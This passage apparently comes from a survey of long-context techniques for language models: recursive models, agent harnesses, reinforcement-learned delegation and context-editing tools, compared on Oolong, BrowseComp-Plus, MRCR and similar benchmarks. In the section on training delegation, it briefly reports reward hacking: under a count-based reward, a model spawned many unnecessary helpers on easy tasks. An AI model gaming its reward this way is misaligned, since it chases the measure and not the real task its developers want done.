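Each call involves only 30 questions, and Python does the counting. The model compared the two totals and correctly answered "less common". The run cost $0.38.

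The run was less thorough than the design allows. The published loop stops after 1,000 of the 3,182 questions, although the task instructions rule out estimates. A sample of that size can show which of two categories is more common if the gap is wide, but it can't give an exact count. The run also made more model calls than necessary, using 382 in this step, while the simplified loop would cover all the questions in 107.

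### Recursion against the plain long prompt

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods using GPT-5, which has a 272,000-token context window. The recursive model used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for its recursive calls. OpenCode is a coding agent. Scores are percentages.

| Method | Questions about code, 23K–4.2M tokens | Web questions, 6M–11M | Oolong, 131K | Oolong-Pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
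| Plain long prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that summarises as it reads | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, code only | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

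The first two tasks are weak tests of reading, because the text often or always exceeded GPT-5's context window. On the multiple-choice questions about code, the plain prompt did no better than guessing. The web questions come from BrowseComp-Plus, but each came with only 1,000 documents, always including the necessary ones. The 91.3% is therefore not comparable to the 70.1% that GPT-5 scored as a search agent on all 100,195 documents. OpenCode did as well as the recursive model on both tasks once the text was in a file, so these tasks required a way to search the text but not recursion.

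Oolong and Oolong-Pairs are more informative because the whole text fits in the prompt. On Oolong, the recursive model with one level of calls scored 56.0% and the plain prompt 44.0%, a difference of about six questions out of 50. When the recursive model could run code but not call a model, it scored below the plain prompt because it had to sort the questions by keyword.

Oolong-Pairs asks for every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked about a place. The plain prompt scored almost nothing on a text of only 32,000 tokens, but the answers can be very long. One run returned 10,731 pairs, or roughly 86,000 tokens if each pair takes eight. A program can generate such a list with two nested loops, while a model answering directly must write out every pair. The recursive model scored 43.9 with code alone, so the length of the answers, rather than poor reading, probably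 explains much of the gap.

Recursion cost more than a plain prompt on texts that fit in the context window, averaging $0.43 per question against $0.14 on Oolong and $0.33 against $0.16 on Oolong-Pairs. On the web questions, it was cheaper at $0.99 than reading all the documents once, which Zhang and colleagues estimate would cost $1.50 to $2.75 even with GPT-5-mini. A few very long runs raise the averages, and the median recursive run cost less than the median plain prompt.

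The plain prompt was also competitive in several cases. Both it and recursion solved the needle tests, and recursion was consistently ahead on Oolong only above about 16,000 tokens. With Qwen3-Coder, the plain prompt scored 36.0% on Oolong, compared with 24.0% for OpenCode with a file. Recursion scored 48.0% with one level, 26.0% with up to two and 32.0% with up to three. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and more levels created more opportunities for them. In one Oolong-Pairs run, it stored the finished list in a variable, rebuilt it five times, and then gave a different, wrong answer.

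An independent reproduction was less favourable. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran two open models on 20 Oolong questions with texts of up to about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% with the plain prompt, 60.0% with one level of recursion and 55.0% with two. On a simple needle test, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 100% to 85% and then 70%, while the time per question rose from 3.6 to 89.3 and then 344.5 seconds. Some failures were unrelated to reading, as when Kimi K2 returned Python code instead of the number the code would print. DeepSeek's Oolong score rose from 0% to 42.1% with one level of recursion, but this is not a real gain, because its plain-prompt answers were right but in the wrong format. Wang's figures are rough, since they come from 20 questions and a single run, but Kimi K2 answered about five more questions correctly without recursion, which shows that recursion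 doesn't help every model.

### Calling full agents instead of bare models

In Zhang and colleagues' one-level design, each call goes to a model with no tools. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) replaces these calls with agents. A parent agent writes a script that starts many sub-agents in parallel, each with its own context window, files, search tools and ability to run code. Sub-agents can start further sub-agents, to a depth of three by default.

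In the main test, every agent used GPT-5 to answer 199 Oolong questions about texts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The scores for the other three methods come from an earlier paper that also used GPT-5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Full text in the prompt | 59.2% |
| Recursive language model | 64.4% |
| Codex, a single coding agent | 71.8% |
| Recursion over full agents | 81.4% |

Because the model was the same, the harness probably caused the 9.6-point gain over Codex, which tended to classify entries with text patterns instead of having a model judge each one. Lumer and colleagues say that the recursive language model does worse because it has no tools and can't run code, which is odd because its main model works by writing Python. Their own system scored 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5, but they didn't measure its cost.

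The 22-point gap between the recursive agents and the full prompt may come mostly from texts that exceed GPT-5's window. These make up four of the 13 text lengths, which have roughly equal numbers of questions. If the full prompt scored zero on them, it must have scored about 86% on the other nine lengths, where the recursive agents averaged about 87%. If the earlier researchers instead cut the long texts to fit and the model guessed some answers correctly, the full prompt scored below 86% on the texts that fit. The gap on those texts could therefore be anything from negligible to large.

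### Training a model to delegate

The systems so far rely on prompting to make a model split up its work. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained models to do it with reinforcement learning. One model plays every role, and each copy that takes on a task, whether the original task or a part of it, earns its own reward:

$$R = s + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

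Here $s$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the copy did its task, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores of the helper copies it delegated to, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for good delegation. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a copy earns 1.3 if it succeeds and three of its four helpers do too. When the researchers replaced the average with the number of successful helpers, the model launched many helpers on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed.

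Their main test was a crafting game with invented recipes, in which the agent may have to make an item's ingredients from other ingredients first. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on recipes four to six levels deep. With a window of only 8,000 tokens, the delegating agent solved 95% of the test tasks and an agent trained to work alone solved 24%. On recipes seven to nine levels deep, the figures were 88% and 0%.

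Lack of space explains much of that gap, but not all. Gandhi and colleagues repeated the test with a 256,000-token window, more than any of the tasks needed. The single agent solved 87% of tasks at the difficulty it had trained on, compared with 98% for the delegating agent. On the deeper recipes, it solved only 20%, compared with 88%.

They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the part of Oolong that uses *Dungeons & Dragons* transcripts. The training window was 32,000 tokens, and the transcripts were at least 55,000 tokens long. On transcripts averaging 55,000 to 175,000 tokens, the delegating agent scored 0.320 out of 1 and the lone agent 0.203. The test window was 256,000 tokens, so the transcripts fit, but the lone agent had learned in training to rely on text matching instead of reading. The result therefore shows that delegation can make up for a small training window, but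 not that it beats reading everything. The delegating agent was also 14 times slower on questions where both scored.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to solve MRCR as a recursive model, using texts of up to 64,000 tokens with two near-identical passages. The model also improved on texts of up to a million tokens with eight such passages.

### Tools for a model's own context

Other designs put the text in the prompt and let the model change what stays there. *Sculptor* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives models tools to divide the context into fragments, replace a fragment with a summary, hide it, restore it, and search everything by keyword. In one test, the model must give the latest value of each of 46 items whose values change up to 256 times, so nearly everything in the prompt is out of date.

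With these tools, Claude Sonnet 4's average score on that test rose from 84.0% to 89.9%, though on the shortest version, about 1,000 tokens, it fell from 99.1% to 90.4%. On questions that require combining two to five scattered facts, its score rose from 67% to 94%. These gains depended on instructions written for each test. With general instructions, Claude used nine tenths of its tool calls for searches and reached its limit of 20 calls before it had dealt with the old values.

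After training, a 13-billion-parameter model with the tools improved from 22.5% to 99.4% on the changing values and from 46.3% to 85.7% on MRCR. Its average context shrank by 76% to 89% on the three tests with the most clutter. It gained only 1.5 points on LongBench v2 and lost 0.6 points on FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions. Hiding text evidently helps when most of it is misleading, but does little for realistic documents.

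For working agents, the main benefit of shortening the context is lower cost. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke et al., 2026) gave seven recent models two tools for shortening their own history in coding sessions that interleaved many tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cut the cost of a session by 16% to 58% compared with keeping everything. Their scores fell by a few percent on the easier sessions and rose on the harder ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never used the main tool. With the tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 71 of 80 dependent coding steps, compared with 76 when it kept everything. Claude Fable 5.1 shortened its context about as much but saved almost nothing, because its cached text costs only a fortieth of the normal price.

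Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, went further and made agents replace their whole history with a short note after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 70.2% of issues this way and 70.0% with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 82.4% with notes and 84.4% with its full history. But the full histories were short, with medians of 32,000 and 18,000 tokens respectively.

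A long window seems to matter more in long runs. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks for up to 12 hours, with either a 200,000-token or a million-token window. Both versions could save notes and files outside the context. The million-token version was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after 12.

### When the text already fits

The comparisons that most directly address the main question use text that fits in the window, because the prompt then contains everything the tools could find. The broadest evidence also comes from Belcak and colleagues, who ran Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven long-text tests, including LongBench v2, needle tests and questions over sets of real reports. They compared giving the model the full text in its prompt with having it read parts of the text from files using shell commands.

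GPT-5.6 Sol did better with files in every configuration, by 1.0 to 30.9 points. Opus 4.5 ranged from 0.4 points worse to 40.0 points better. Several of the tests go well beyond Opus's 200,000-token limit, so some of its gains may come from texts that didn't fit in its window. GPT-5.6 Sol's window is 1.05 million tokens, and among these tests apparently only the longest LongBench v2 texts exceed it. Belcak and colleagues estimate that reading from files cost 4 to 233 times less, partly on the assumption that a model with a short window is cheaper to run.

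Length is therefore not the only obstacle, and a larger window would not have helped GPT-5.6 Sol with texts that already fit. Outdated entries are part of the problem. When Li and colleagues hid them in their test of changing values, the model's attention to the correct value rose for 43 of 46 items, by 9.9% on average. Tasks such as counting thousands of labels are another part, because a program does them exactly while a model does them by generating text. In these experiments, a long prompt did not replace tools for working through a text.

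Later training may remove the advantage of a recursive harness. In Wang's small sample, Kimi K2 already did better on Oolong by reading the text directly than by exploring it. Reading improves quickly with training, as it did on Oolong when Xie and colleagues trained a model on tables. A harness that compensates for poor reading would then only add cost and delay.

However, training also improves the models that explore, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, still gained from files. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a reason to expect the advantage to last on unfamiliar tasks. It argues that an ordinary chain of reasoning can imitate recursion, so it loses little on problems like those in training. But a model that sees the entire text can also learn shortcuts that work only on the training data, and recursion hides the material those shortcuts depend on. Results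 from the crafting game fit this argument. When both agents had ample room, the lone agent was 11 points behind on recipes of the trained depth and 68 points behind on deeper ones.
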